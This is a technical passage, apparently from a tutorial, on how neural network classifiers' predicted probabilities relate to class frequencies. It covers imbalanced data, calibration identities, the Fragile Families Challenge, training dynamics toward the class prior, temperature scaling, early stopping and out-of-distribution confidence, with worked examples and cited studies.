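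According to *Unbalanced Classes*, a tutorial on classification, the main concern about imbalanced training data is that a model "may never predict very small classes". For the strong test, lowering the cut-off is enough to prevent this, as it was in the ovarian tumour study. A cut-off of 20% suits a disease for which missing an ill patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one. The strong test puts 170 patients above that cut-off, including 80 of the 100 who are ill. No cut-off helps much with the weak test. Treating everyone above 10% would reach 55 ill patients out of 460 treated, compared with 46 if the 460 were picked at random.

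### The average prediction for true positives

A calibrated model's predictions for patients who turn out to be ill can be low on average. An identity shows exactly how low. Let p be a patient's predicted risk, and let E stand for an average over all patients. Calibration here means that among patients with a prediction of p, a share p is ill. Each group of patients with the same prediction therefore contributes to the ill patients in proportion to p, and to the healthy ones in proportion to 1 − p. The two average predictions are

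mean prediction among the ill = E(p²) / π

mean prediction among the healthy = (π − E(p²)) / (1 − π)

Since the mean prediction is π, the variance of the predictions, Var(p), equals E(p²) − π². Subtracting the second line from the first then gives

mean among the ill − mean among the healthy = Var(p) / (π(1 − π)) = R²

The denominator, π(1 − π), is the variance of the labels when illness counts as 1 and health as 0. For a calibrated model, this variance is the sum of Var(p) and the average label variance among patients with the same prediction. R² is therefore the share of label variance that the predictions explain. Rearranging the identity gives a mean prediction of π + (1 − π)R² for ill patients and π(1 − R²) for healthy ones.

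| | R² | Mean prediction for ill patients | Mean prediction for healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test | 0.313 | 38.1% | 6.9% |
| Weak test | 0.0036 | 10.3% | 10.0% |

Both tests give exactly the right risk for each result, so their low average predictions for ill patients don't indicate miscalibration. The informative model in the earlier disease example, which predicts risks of 82% and 2%, has an R² of 0.64 and still gives ill patients an average risk of only 67.6%. A calibrated model can average 100% for ill patients only if it predicts every label with certainty.

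Medical statisticians call the difference between the two averages the discrimination slope. Tjur proposed it in 2009 as the coefficient of discrimination. For a calibrated model, it equals the proportion by which the model's Brier score is lower than the constant prediction's. Pencina, Fine and D'Agostino (*Discrimination slope and integrated discrimination improvement*, 2016) show that a simple recalibration makes the two quantities equal. They also warn that correcting calibration in the large and the slope on the log-odds scale does not remove every form of miscalibration.

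### Are probabilities for the rare class unreliable?

Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) claim in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* that supervised learning on imbalanced data systematically underestimates the probabilities of minority-class cases, "despite ostensibly good overall calibration". Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2023) cite this in *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* as an established weakness of standard calibration procedures.

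Low average predictions for minority-class cases do not by themselves show that anything is wrong. With the strong test, ill patients receive an average predicted risk of 38.1%, which is 61.9 points below their outcome of 100%. Healthy patients receive an average of 6.9%, which is 6.9 points above their outcome of zero. These errors cancel when added up over the 100 ill and 900 healthy patients, as calibration in the large requires. The average error is nine times as large for the ill because there are nine times as many healthy patients. Any calibrated model that can't predict every label with certainty will produce this pattern on an imbalanced dataset.

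Calibration compares patients who receive the same prediction, whereas the claim is about patients who have the same outcome. A doctor doesn't know the outcome when the prediction is made, so they can't look up the risk "for ill patients". A model that predicts 100% for everybody also gets the best score when the score is calculated only on true positives.

The probabilities would be unreliable if, among patients given a risk of 5%, far more than 5% turned out to be ill. Overall calibration can be good despite such a fault when few patients receive high predictions. For example, suppose a model gives 30% instead of 47.1% to patients who test positive on the strong test, and the correct 2.4% to the rest. It understates the risk of the patients who test positive by 17 points, but its ECE is only 0.029 because they make up just 17% of all patients. The claim could therefore be true of particular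 models and datasets, but showing this requires comparing predicted and observed rates among the higher predictions.

To correct the bias, Wallace and Dahabreh average many models, each calibrated on a random sample with equal numbers of both classes. They report large improvements on minority-class cases with little effect on overall calibration. In the two-test example, calibrating to a balanced sample does improve the figures for ill patients, but at the expense of everyone else:

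| Strong test | Original predictions | Predictions calibrated to balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after a positive or negative result | 47.1% or 2.4% | 88.9% or 18.2% |
| Mean prediction for all patients | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| Mean prediction for ill patients | 38.1% | 74.7% |
| Brier score for ill patients only | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Brier score for all patients | 0.124 | 0.225 |

The balanced predictions use the same test results, so they contain no new information about who is ill. Their Brier score over all patients is worse than the constant model's 0.180, but their discrimination slope rises from 31 to 49 points, which shows that the slope is misleading for a miscalibrated model. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same kind of overestimation when they balanced the classes for logistic regression. A method that starts from balanced samples can avoid this overestimation only by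 converting the probabilities back to the original class frequencies or applying a correction with a similar effect.

### Evictions, layoffs and job training

The Fragile Families Challenge, from sociology, is a well-documented case of a weak signal in real data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised it and reported on it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15 for children in a long-running study of births in large US cities around 2000. The data contained 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for evaluation.

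160 teams made valid submissions, many using machine-learning methods. The score was R² on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen, with zero meaning no better than predicting the training average for everybody. The best submissions reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark regression with four variables did only slightly worse than the best submissions and beat many of the others.

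Three of the outcomes were yes-or-no events: whether the family was evicted, whether the child's main carer was laid off, and whether the carer took part in job training. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these three in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. The last two columns of the table come from applying the identity to their figures, assuming that the best submissions were calibrated.

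| Event | Share of families | R² of benchmark | Best R² | Implied mean prediction where it happened | Implied mean prediction where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff | 21% | 0.009 | 0.028 | 23.2% | 20.4% |
| Job training | 23% | 0.049 | 0.050 | 26.9% | 21.9% |
| Eviction | 6% | 0.014 | 0.044 | 10.1% | 5.7% |

Even the best model would thus have given evicted families an average eviction risk of about 10%. Predicting 10% for an evicted family gives a squared error of about 0.81, while predicting 5.7% for a family that was not evicted gives about 0.003. Salganik and colleagues observed this pattern for all three events, with large errors for families that experienced the event and small errors for the others.

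They also found that the submissions were much better at predicting each other than at predicting the truth. Weak evidence makes this likely, because it keeps the predictions of even quite different models close to the prior, and therefore close to each other. With an R² of 0.044, calibrated eviction predictions have a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points, while the typical (root-mean-square) gap between prediction and outcome is 23 points.

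Domingue and colleagues measure the value of a prediction by how much someone using it can expect to win in a bet against someone with less information. Someone with the best eviction predictions can expect to win 0.7 cents per dollar against someone who knows only the average eviction rate. In a bet on who survived the Titanic, knowing the passengers' sex and ticket class is worth 35 cents per dollar.

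### Telling a weak signal from a missed one

A model that ignores the strong test completely is the same as the constant model, so its ECE is zero. It gives every patient the same prediction, so any check that groups patients by prediction puts them all in one group and can't reveal the failure. The model also meets Błasiok and colleagues' condition that no adjustment of the predictions alone can lower the loss.

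A developer can check for a missed signal by training a second, preferably more flexible, model on the same inputs and comparing the two models' cross-entropy on held-out data. If the second model does clearly better, the first one missed a signal. In the example, using the strong test would cut the cross-entropy from 0.325 to 0.212. A related check compares predicted and observed rates among patients who share a feature. Among patients with a positive result, the model predicts a 10% chance of illness, but 47% are ill.

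The second model also needs enough data to find the signal, and the developer needs enough held-out data to confirm it. Using the weak test lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.0018 nats. The expected difference in illness rates between patients with positive and negative results is 3.6 percentage points. With 1,000 held-out patients, the standard error of that difference is 1.9 points, so the developer could easily miss it. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.6 points and the difference would be clear.

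Domingue and colleagues simulated how training set size affects a model with a single input variable, using 50 to 10,000 examples. When a one-standard-deviation increase in the variable added 0.1 to the log-odds, a slightly weaker signal than the weak test's, the fitted model's advantage over predicting the average grew with the number of examples. When the increase added only 0.01, the model had almost no advantage at any size, and its predictions after fitting to a small sample were substantially worse than the true probabilities. Training on little data can therefore leave a real signal unlearned, but it can also move predictions away from the prior without justification, as happens when a network memorises noisy labels.

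The training objective can also keep predictions closer to the class prior. Muttenthaler and colleagues propose training a network on small sets of examples, where it must identify the class that two members of the set share. They analyse a two-class dataset in which almost all inputs are identical and have random labels, while a few rare inputs always have the same label. Ordinary cross-entropy would give those rare inputs a probability of 100% for their class, whereas the best prediction under the set-based loss approaches two thirds as the inputs become rarer. Muttenthaler and colleagues consider this caution desirable in safety-critical uses, since a handful of examples may be mislabelled. If the labels are right, however, the model is underconfident on those inputs, and comparing its predictions with the observed labels would show this.

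In the Fragile Families Challenge, the four-variable benchmark's eviction predictions were closer to the average than they needed to be, since the best submission explained about three times as much of the variance. Choosing the best of 160 submissions on the evaluation data exaggerates its score, though Salganik and colleagues consider the effect small. For job training, by contrast, no team improved noticeably on the benchmark.

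Failing to find a better model is weaker evidence than finding one. The teams all had the same data, with fewer than 140 evictions in the training half, so they could all have missed a signal too faint to detect in that sample. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said in an article by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. She thought it was too early to know which. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to look for causes that the dataset might not show.

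A Dutch competition has since tested whether more data would help (Sivak and Stulp, 2026, *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*). The task was to predict whether people aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Participants submitted more than 70 models, ranging from logistic regression to a fine-tuned large language model. The data came from the register of the country's whole population and from a much smaller survey that also asked people whether they intended to have children.

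Predictions from either the survey or the register data were only modestly accurate, though the survey-based ones were slightly better. Adding the best register-based prediction to the best survey-based model improved it only slightly. Sivak and Stulp conclude that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for the modest accuracy, which may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes. But even the best models fell short of the accuracy that chance in conception and pregnancy would allow, so some of the remaining uncertainty may come from facts neither source records or from patterns none of the models learned.

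## How predictions move from label frequencies to overconfidence during training

Predictions also stay near the training class prior at the start of training, however informative the inputs are. Training for long enough can push the same predictions towards 0% and 100%, well past the true probabilities.

### The first training steps

If all K logits start at zero, softmax gives every class a probability of 1/K. The bias gradient for class k is the mean prediction minus the label frequency f_k, so it starts at 1/K − f_k. A gradient descent step on the biases shifts each class's logit by the same amount for every input, so predictions move towards the label frequencies before the network can distinguish inputs. The weights can separate inputs only through features that differ between classes, and their gradients are often smaller.

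The strong test from the disease example shows the difference. We code a positive result as 0.83 and a negative one as −0.17, so that the feature averages zero over the 1,000 patients. When every prediction is 50%, the slope of the loss is 0.40 with respect to the bias and −0.063 with respect to the weight on the test result. The table shows gradient descent on all patients at once, with a step size of 1.

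| Steps | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| 13 | 22% | 12% | 14% |
| At the minimum | 47% | 2% | 10% |

After 13 steps, the predicted risk for patients with a positive result is 22%, less than half the correct risk, even though the test result has been an input from the start. Their predicted risk begins to rise only after this point. If the two classes were equally common, the bias gradient would be zero at the start and this phase would not occur. Real networks start from small random weights, so their first logits are close to zero rather than exactly zero.

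### Learning the constant solution first

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, studied this phase in deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. These networks can compute only linear functions, but in suitable cases the equations for their training can be solved exactly. The task had eight inputs with three correct labels each, and some labels belonged to several inputs while others belonged to only one. The main theory uses squared error, for which the optimal constant solution (OCS) is the average of the label lists.

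The analysis treats a bias as the weight on an extra input feature that always equals 1. It then splits the correlations between inputs and labels into separate patterns, called modes, each with a strength s. In a two-layer network with small initial weights, the size of a mode at time t is

a(t) = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(d × a_0)) × exp(−2st/τ))

where a_0 is the mode's initial size, d is its strength in the correlations among the inputs, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The size follows an S-shaped curve from a_0 up to s/d, and a mode with twice the strength takes roughly half as long to learn. The constant mode links the average input to the average label list, so learning it moves predictions towards the OCS. The extra feature strengthens this mode even if the bias itself starts at zero.

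By the theorem, the constant mode is the strongest, and so the fastest to learn, if three conditions hold. All similarities between inputs and between label lists must be positive, every example must have the same total similarity to the whole training set, and no other mode may be equally strong.

Ordinary classification does not generally meet these conditions. If each example has a single label, its label similarity is 1 to examples of its own class and 0 to all others, so the similarities sum to the same total for every example only when the classes are equally common. To construct a solvable example with unequal frequencies, Rubruck and colleagues give the rarer input two labels, which they concede looks artificial. The evidence for ordinary classification therefore comes from the bias gradient at the start of training and from experiments.

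In the main experiments, convolutional networks learned eight classes of handwritten digits from MNIST, with the same hierarchical labels and squared error. Early in training, the networks gave almost the same output for every image, and this output was close to the OCS. Later they learned to distinguish the digits. Networks trained on photographs from CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

The paper's appendix extends the result to cross-entropy with experiments. In one, networks learned to classify two digits, one twice as common as the other. The cross-entropy networks started fairly close to the OCS, since equal probabilities are not far from two thirds and one third, but they still moved closer to it before they learned the digits. Networks that predicted 40 facial attributes in the CelebA dataset also moved towards the attribute frequencies, with both binary cross-entropy and squared error.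 No theorem in the paper covers these cases.

Ten people learned the hierarchical task over three days, with pictures of planets as inputs and plants as labels. For each planet, they chose three plants and then saw the correct answer. Early on, they chose the plants shared by many planets too often, as the networks did. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without a similar phase, so the task doesn't make this error inevitable. But the comparison between people and networks is qualitative and can't show what causes the pattern in people.

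Bias terms are not necessary for the effect in nonlinear networks. Convolutional networks without them still moved towards the OCS on ordinary MNIST images. Images of different digits have much in common, and what they share can act like a feature that is always on. To remove it, Rubruck and colleagues placed each digit class on its own orthogonal subspace of a larger image, so that images from different classes were uncorrelated. On these images, the networks without bias terms did not approach the OCS early in training. This supports the explanation, although the change also makes the task easier because the location of the active pixels now reveals the class.

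### Starting at the class prior

Developers can skip much of this phase by setting the initial output biases to match the label frequencies. For two classes, the bias should be the log-odds of the prior, which is −2.20 in the disease example. For more classes, each b_k can be set to log f_k, because softmax turns these logits back into the frequencies. With these biases and zero initial weights, the bias gradient starts at zero, and the predicted risk after a positive result on the strong test rises from the first step.

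The initial predicted probability matters most when one class is very rare. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, trained a detector that checks about 100,000 locations in each image, few of which contain an object. Suppose there are 1,000 background locations for every object. If the detector initially gives every location a 50% probability of containing an object, the background accounts for 99.9% of the initial cross-entropy loss. Starting at 1% reduces that share to 69%. Lin and colleagues found that a low starting probability for the rare class, such as 1%, made training more stable under heavy imbalance with both cross-entropy and focal loss.

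*Learning to Detect Objects with a 1 Megapixel Event Camera* (2020) initializes its softmax classifier to predict background with 99% probability. With C object classes, it sets the background bias to log(C × 0.99/0.01) and all other biases to zero. This initialization doesn't change the loss function, so a minimum of the loss still requires the same mean prediction.

### Growing logits on separable training data

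Late in training, a flexible network may classify every training example correctly. Scaling up all its logits by the same factor then raises the probability of every true label, which lowers the loss. Without a penalty on the weights, no finite set of logits minimises the loss, which approaches zero only as the logits grow without limit.

On new data, larger logits also make wrong predictions more confident. Suppose a network with two classes is right on all training examples and on 90% of new ones. Suppose also that the predicted class's logit exceeds the other by the same amount, or lead, on every example.

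| Logit lead | Confidence | Training cross-entropy | Cross-entropy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4.0 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8.0 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

Accuracy on new data is 90% in every row. Until the lead reaches 2.2, growing logits make the network less underconfident. Beyond that, further growth still lowers the training loss but makes the network overconfident on new data.

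In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to overconfidence in 2017. On CIFAR-100, they found that an older five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, but a 110-layer ResNet was far more confident than accurate. When they trained a similar ResNet, its test error fell from 29% to 27% after a drop in the learning rate, but its cross-entropy on the test set rose because its probability estimates got worse.

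Calibration error also increased with network depth and width, and with weaker weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Guo and colleagues do not claim that these factors cause miscalibration, though the growth of logits would lead us to expect the effect of weight decay. They tested networks from 2017 or earlier, and later studies have found that calibration varies considerably with architecture and training choices.

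In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti and colleagues (2020) compared the test loss on correctly classified and misclassified images for the ResNet-50 that memorised its CIFAR-10 training images. Its test cross-entropy and ECE both rose after the 150th pass through the data, when they cut the learning rate. The increase in cross-entropy came entirely from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling, as in the two-class example.

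They also compared the size of the last-layer weights under cross-entropy and focal loss. The cross-entropy network started with smaller weights, but they became larger than the focal-loss networks' weights between the 150th and 250th passes, around when its calibration got worse. The timing fits the explanation, but the result comes from one architecture on one dataset.

### Temperature scaling

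Temperature scaling reverses the growth of the logits after training, by dividing all of them by a single number T.

1. Train the network, then freeze its weights.
2. Compute its logits on held-out validation examples.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those examples when softmax uses the logits divided by T.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by this T before applying softmax.

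Dividing logits of 2, 1 and 0 by a temperature of T = 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In the two-class example, a T of 1.82 reduces the logit difference from 4 to 2.2 and the confidence from 98.2% to 90%.

Guo and colleagues measured ECE before and after temperature scaling on image and text datasets, including these:

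| Dataset and network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News, averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters, averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, removed most of the calibration error on the image datasets. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear transformation of the logits, can represent everything temperature scaling can, but it overfitted the validation set and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. Temperature scaling assumes that the validation and test data come from the same distribution.

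The temperatures also indicate how far the logits have grown. Mukhoti and colleagues obtained values between 2.1 and 2.8 for cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the best correction divided the logits by more than two. For networks trained with their version of focal loss, the values were between 0.9 and 1.2.

As T increases, predictions move towards equal probabilities, not the class prior. In the disease example, a T of 2 would halve the constant model's log-odds of −2.20 and turn its correct 10% risk into 25%. When classes differ in frequency, temperature scaling can therefore reduce overconfidence but make the mean prediction less accurate. Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, avoids this by fitting an added constant, or intercept, as well as the scaling factor.

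### Memorising uncertain outcomes

In most image datasets, the picture almost completely determines the label, but a patient's outcome can remain uncertain even with perfect knowledge of their scan. *Deep Probability Estimation* (Liu, Kaku et al., 2021) studies problems with this kind of uncertainty, such as predicting rain from radar images and cancer survival from tissue images. Since nobody knows the true probabilities in such data, the paper also introduces an artificial dataset of face photographs in which the probability of a fictional disease depends on the person's age.

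Networks trained with cross-entropy on the artificial data were well calibrated early on. Later they memorised the outcomes, and their predictions for test images collapsed to nearly 0% or 100%. Liu and colleagues then drew new outcomes from the true probabilities before every pass through the data, so the networks had no fixed outcomes to memorise. With the same loss, they stayed well calibrated. This suggests that the finite set of labels caused the collapse, rather than cross-entropy alone.

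A version of this also provably holds for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. When the number of examples and the number of features are large enough, the squared error of the predicted probabilities falls steadily during an initial period of gradient descent. If the ratio of features to examples exceeds a certain threshold, the predictions eventually collapse to 0 and 1, because a linear rule can then separate even random labels and the logits grow without limit.

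In the disease example, suppose a network identifies individual training patients from irrelevant details in their records. For each new patient, it predicts the outcome of the most similar training patient with the same result on the strong test. About 10% of new patients receive a predicted risk near 100%, and the rest receive one near 0%. The mean prediction is still 10%, but 38% of the first group and 7% of the second are ill.

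Liu and colleagues got relatively good calibration by stopping training at the lowest validation loss. Their method, CaPE, starts from that point and alternates between training on the observed outcomes and training on how often the outcome occurred among examples with similar predictions. The second target discourages the network from becoming more confident than the data justify. They report that CaPE did better than existing methods on most measures, on both artificial and real data.

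### Choosing when to stop

Stopping early is harder when accuracy and calibration improve at different times. Mukhoti and colleagues found that stopping a cross-entropy network at its lowest validation ECE improved its test ECE but led to a significantly higher test error.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain this by splitting cross-entropy into a calibration error, which recalibration can remove, and a refinement error, which remains. The Brier score can be split the same way. The two errors usually reach their minimums at different times in training, so the point with the lowest total loss is a compromise between them. Since calibration error is easy to fix after training, they propose stopping when refinement error is lowest.

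After every epoch, the developer fits a temperature on the validation set and records the validation loss after scaling. They then keep the model from the epoch with the lowest scaled loss and apply that epoch's temperature. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this selects a later epoch than ordinary early stopping does, after the unscaled validation loss has begun to rise.

Berta and colleagues tested the method with two architectures on three image datasets, training each network ten times. It generally gave a lower test cross-entropy than stopping at the lowest validation loss and then applying temperature scaling. On tabular data, it helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results were less clear on small or easy datasets.

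Refinement matters because recalibration can't restore information that a model has lost. For the network that copies outcomes from similar patients, the best adjustment replaces its two predictions with the observed rates of 38% and 7%. The network is then calibrated, but its cross-entropy is 0.292, compared with 0.212 for calibrated predictions from the test result alone. Training should have stopped before the network memorised outcomes. In the ResNet that Guo and colleagues followed, by contrast, classification was still improving while calibration worsened, so stopping at the lowest loss would have made the model less accurate.

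The same network also shows why class frequencies matter for temperature scaling. Its two log-odds are about equally far from zero in opposite directions, and dividing both by T keeps them that way. If the low prediction became 7%, the high one would therefore become 93%, not 38%. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling removes all calibration error from a linear model when the two classes are equally common and their features are normally distributed with the same spread, centred on opposite points. They note that an intercept is also needed when one class is more common than the other.

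### What the label frequencies determine at each stage

At zero logits, the mean prediction is 1/K for each class, whatever the label frequencies are. It follows from the bias gradient that the first training steps move the mean prediction towards those frequencies. Experiments, rather than a general theorem, show that deep networks come close to predicting these frequencies for every input before they learn to tell inputs apart. After that, the frequencies constrain the average prediction but not individual ones. Individual predictions can come close to the true probabilities if the network has enough data and training stops in time. If the network memorises the training set instead, its predictions for new inputs may be almost certain and often wrong.

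## What networks predict for inputs unlike their training data

The cross-entropy loss depends only on a network's predictions for the training examples, so two networks with the same training loss can disagree completely about an input far from all of those examples. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the prediction either. If a scan from a new kind of machine almost never occurs among either ill or healthy training patients, its likelihood ratio is one tiny number divided by another, and it can't be estimated from the training data. The prediction therefore depends on how the network extrapolates. A theorem about one common type of network implies that its predicted probability for one class can come close to 1 on such inputs, while in experiments on many datasets, predictions have moved towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), which under cross-entropy is the training class prior.

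### Scaling an input towards infinity

Between layers, many networks apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

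1. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. Among inputs with the same on-off pattern, every logit is a linear function, z_k = v_k · x + a_k. These inputs form a convex region, and a network has only finitely many regions.
2. Multiply the input x by a growing number α. The scaled input moves along a straight line, which can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them.
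3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. The gaps between logits therefore grow in proportion to α, and the probability of the class with the largest v_k · x approaches 100%.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights v_k in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

The constants a_k include the contribution of the bias terms and do not grow with α. Suppose the log-odds of illness in the last region are −2.20 + 0.5α, where −2.20 is the log-odds of a 10% prior. The predicted risk is 15% at α = 1, 94% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 20. In a direction where the log-odds are −2.20 − 0.5α, the predicted risk falls towards zero. Either way, the class prior eventually stops affecting the prediction. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing the logits by a fixed number only means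 a larger α is needed to reach the same confidence.

The result depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose features measure closeness to individual training points. Far from all of those points, the features fade to zero, and the networks provably give every class nearly equal probability. The proof assumes no bias terms. With a bias for each class, the predictions would instead approach the softmax of the biases.

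Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested scaling on random noise images. The median α at which a network reached 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits to 28.1 for one trained on SVHN photographs of house numbers. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% still got a confidence above 95%. These images are unusual, however, because at the CIFAR-10 network's median α of 8.1, about 88% of pixel values would exceed the maximum, and the corrected images would be mostly white.

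### Confidence on unfamiliar images

Confidence usually falls on less extreme images. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that the highest class probability tends to be lower for out-of-distribution inputs than for correctly classified ones, which makes it useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They also noted that networks rarely assign equal probabilities to all classes, because softmax turns moderate differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

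The same pattern appears in the results of Hein and colleagues, whose ordinary networks had these average confidences:

| Trained on | Test images of the same kind | Other image datasets | Random noise | Noise adjusted to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 49–82% | 46% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98% | 72–73% | 72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 74–80% | 83% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 53–59% | 61% | 100% |

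A network that predicted the OCS would have a confidence of 10% if trained on CIFAR-10 and 1% if trained on CIFAR-100, so all these networks were far from it. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80% on house numbers, although its classes are all animals and vehicles. For the last column, Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for one that the network classified with higher confidence. The images they found still looked like noise to a person, but the networks were almost certain about them.

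Hein and colleagues lowered these confidences by also training the network to give all classes equal probability on noise images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on noise to 10%, but confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 76%. The method also makes the network default to a uniform prediction, which differs from the training class prior when classes are not equally common.

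### Measuring the distance to the constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that predictions on high-dimensional inputs tend to revert to the optimal constant solution (OCS) as the inputs become less like the training data. They tested this for three losses, each with a different OCS.

| Loss | What the network predicts | OCS |
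|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | the probability of each class | the training class prior |
| Squared error | the reward for each possible decision | the average reward for each decision |
| Gaussian likelihood | the mean and spread of a number, such as a person's age | the mean and spread of the training labels |

The experiments used convolutional networks trained on seven image datasets and a transformer, DistilBERT, trained on Amazon product reviews. Some test sets contained artificially corrupted images, such as blurred faces. Others differed from the training data in more natural ways. For example, the networks trained on ImageNet photographs were tested on sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes, and the skin lesion networks were tested on images from patients in other countries.

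The out-of-distribution score measures how unfamiliar a test set is, using a simple classifier trained to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The score is the average probability this classifier gives to the correct source for the test inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. For images, the classifier was a linear model on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

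For the cross-entropy and Gaussian networks, the distance to the OCS was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from each prediction to the OCS, averaged over the test set. For the squared-error networks, it was the mean squared difference. Predictions were generally closer to the OCS on test sets with higher scores across the datasets and losses, and this pattern held over five training runs per network.

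Kang and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in both measures. A test set that contains only one easily recognised part of the training data would get a high score even though the network handles it well. Distances to the OCS are comparable only between datasets with similar label frequencies, because predictions for a test set full of one class should be far from the OCS. The results also concern changes in distance, and don't establish that predictions come close enough to the OCS to substitute for it reliably.

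### Poorly aligned features

Kang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how features and weights interact. The features contribute w · h to a logit, which equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the prior is 10% and perfectly aligned features would add 4.40 to the log-odds.

| Angle between features and weights | Added to the log-odds | Predicted risk |
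|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.40 | 90% |
| 60° | 2.20 | 50% |
| 80° | 0.76 | 19% |
| 90° | 0 | 10% |

Training aligns the weights of each layer in a deep network with the features of training inputs, which often occupy only a few directions. The features of an unfamiliar input may point in other directions, so each layer passes a smaller signal to the next. Near the end of the network, the biases then determine most of the output.

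Kang and colleagues measured the features and weights in the layers of a small network given rotated MNIST digits and a ResNet given CIFAR-10 images with added noise. As the rotation or noise increased, a smaller share of the features lay in the main directions of the weights. In the later layers, the product of weights and features also shrank. The same trends appeared in a larger ResNet tested on ImageNet sketches and renditions, and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale features between layers.

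They then set the input to one of the last layers to zero and calculated the output from the remaining constants. This output was close to the OCS for both the cross-entropy and the squared-error networks.

Cross-entropy does not guarantee this match, since its minimum fixes the average prediction over the training set but not the prediction for zero features. If the only feature in the strong test example is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one, the fitted bias is −3.70. A patient whose feature is zero then gets the 2.4% risk of a negative result, although the mean prediction is still 10%. A network may similarly treat missing features as evidence, for example if patients without bright spots on a scan are usually healthy.

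### A theorem for simplified networks

Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified setting in which gradient descent with infinitely small steps trains a deep ReLU network on two classes. The network has no biases, so it is homogeneous: multiplying all its weights by a positive number multiplies its output by a power of that number. The loss is exponential, inputs have length at most 1, and the network classifies every training example correctly.

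Earlier results imply that training favours solutions with small weights that classify every example by a sufficient margin. In deep and wide networks, each layer's weight matrix then has nearly rank one, so it passes on little except the part of its input along a single direction. Training inputs must produce features along these directions, or the network could not fit them. If an unfamiliar input has only a small component along any layer's direction, the theorem gives an upper limit on the size of the network's output.

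As printed, that limit contains a term that does not vanish even when the component is zero and the network is very deep, so the limit alone does not guarantee a small output. An earlier step in the proof has a smaller term that vanishes with depth, so the argument can probably be strengthened. The theorem also assumes the poor alignment. To explain why unfamiliar inputs have it, Kang and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that training never optimises the network for them.

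One analysis represents the prior as a single bias added to the network's output. It shows that this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, over the margin points, which are the training examples the network classifies by the narrowest margin. With 900 healthy and 100 ill patients in the training data, the bias favours health if the margin points have a similar class mix. If there are five margin points from each class, the sum and the bias are both zero, so the default predicted probability of illness is 50% instead of the 10% found in the training data.

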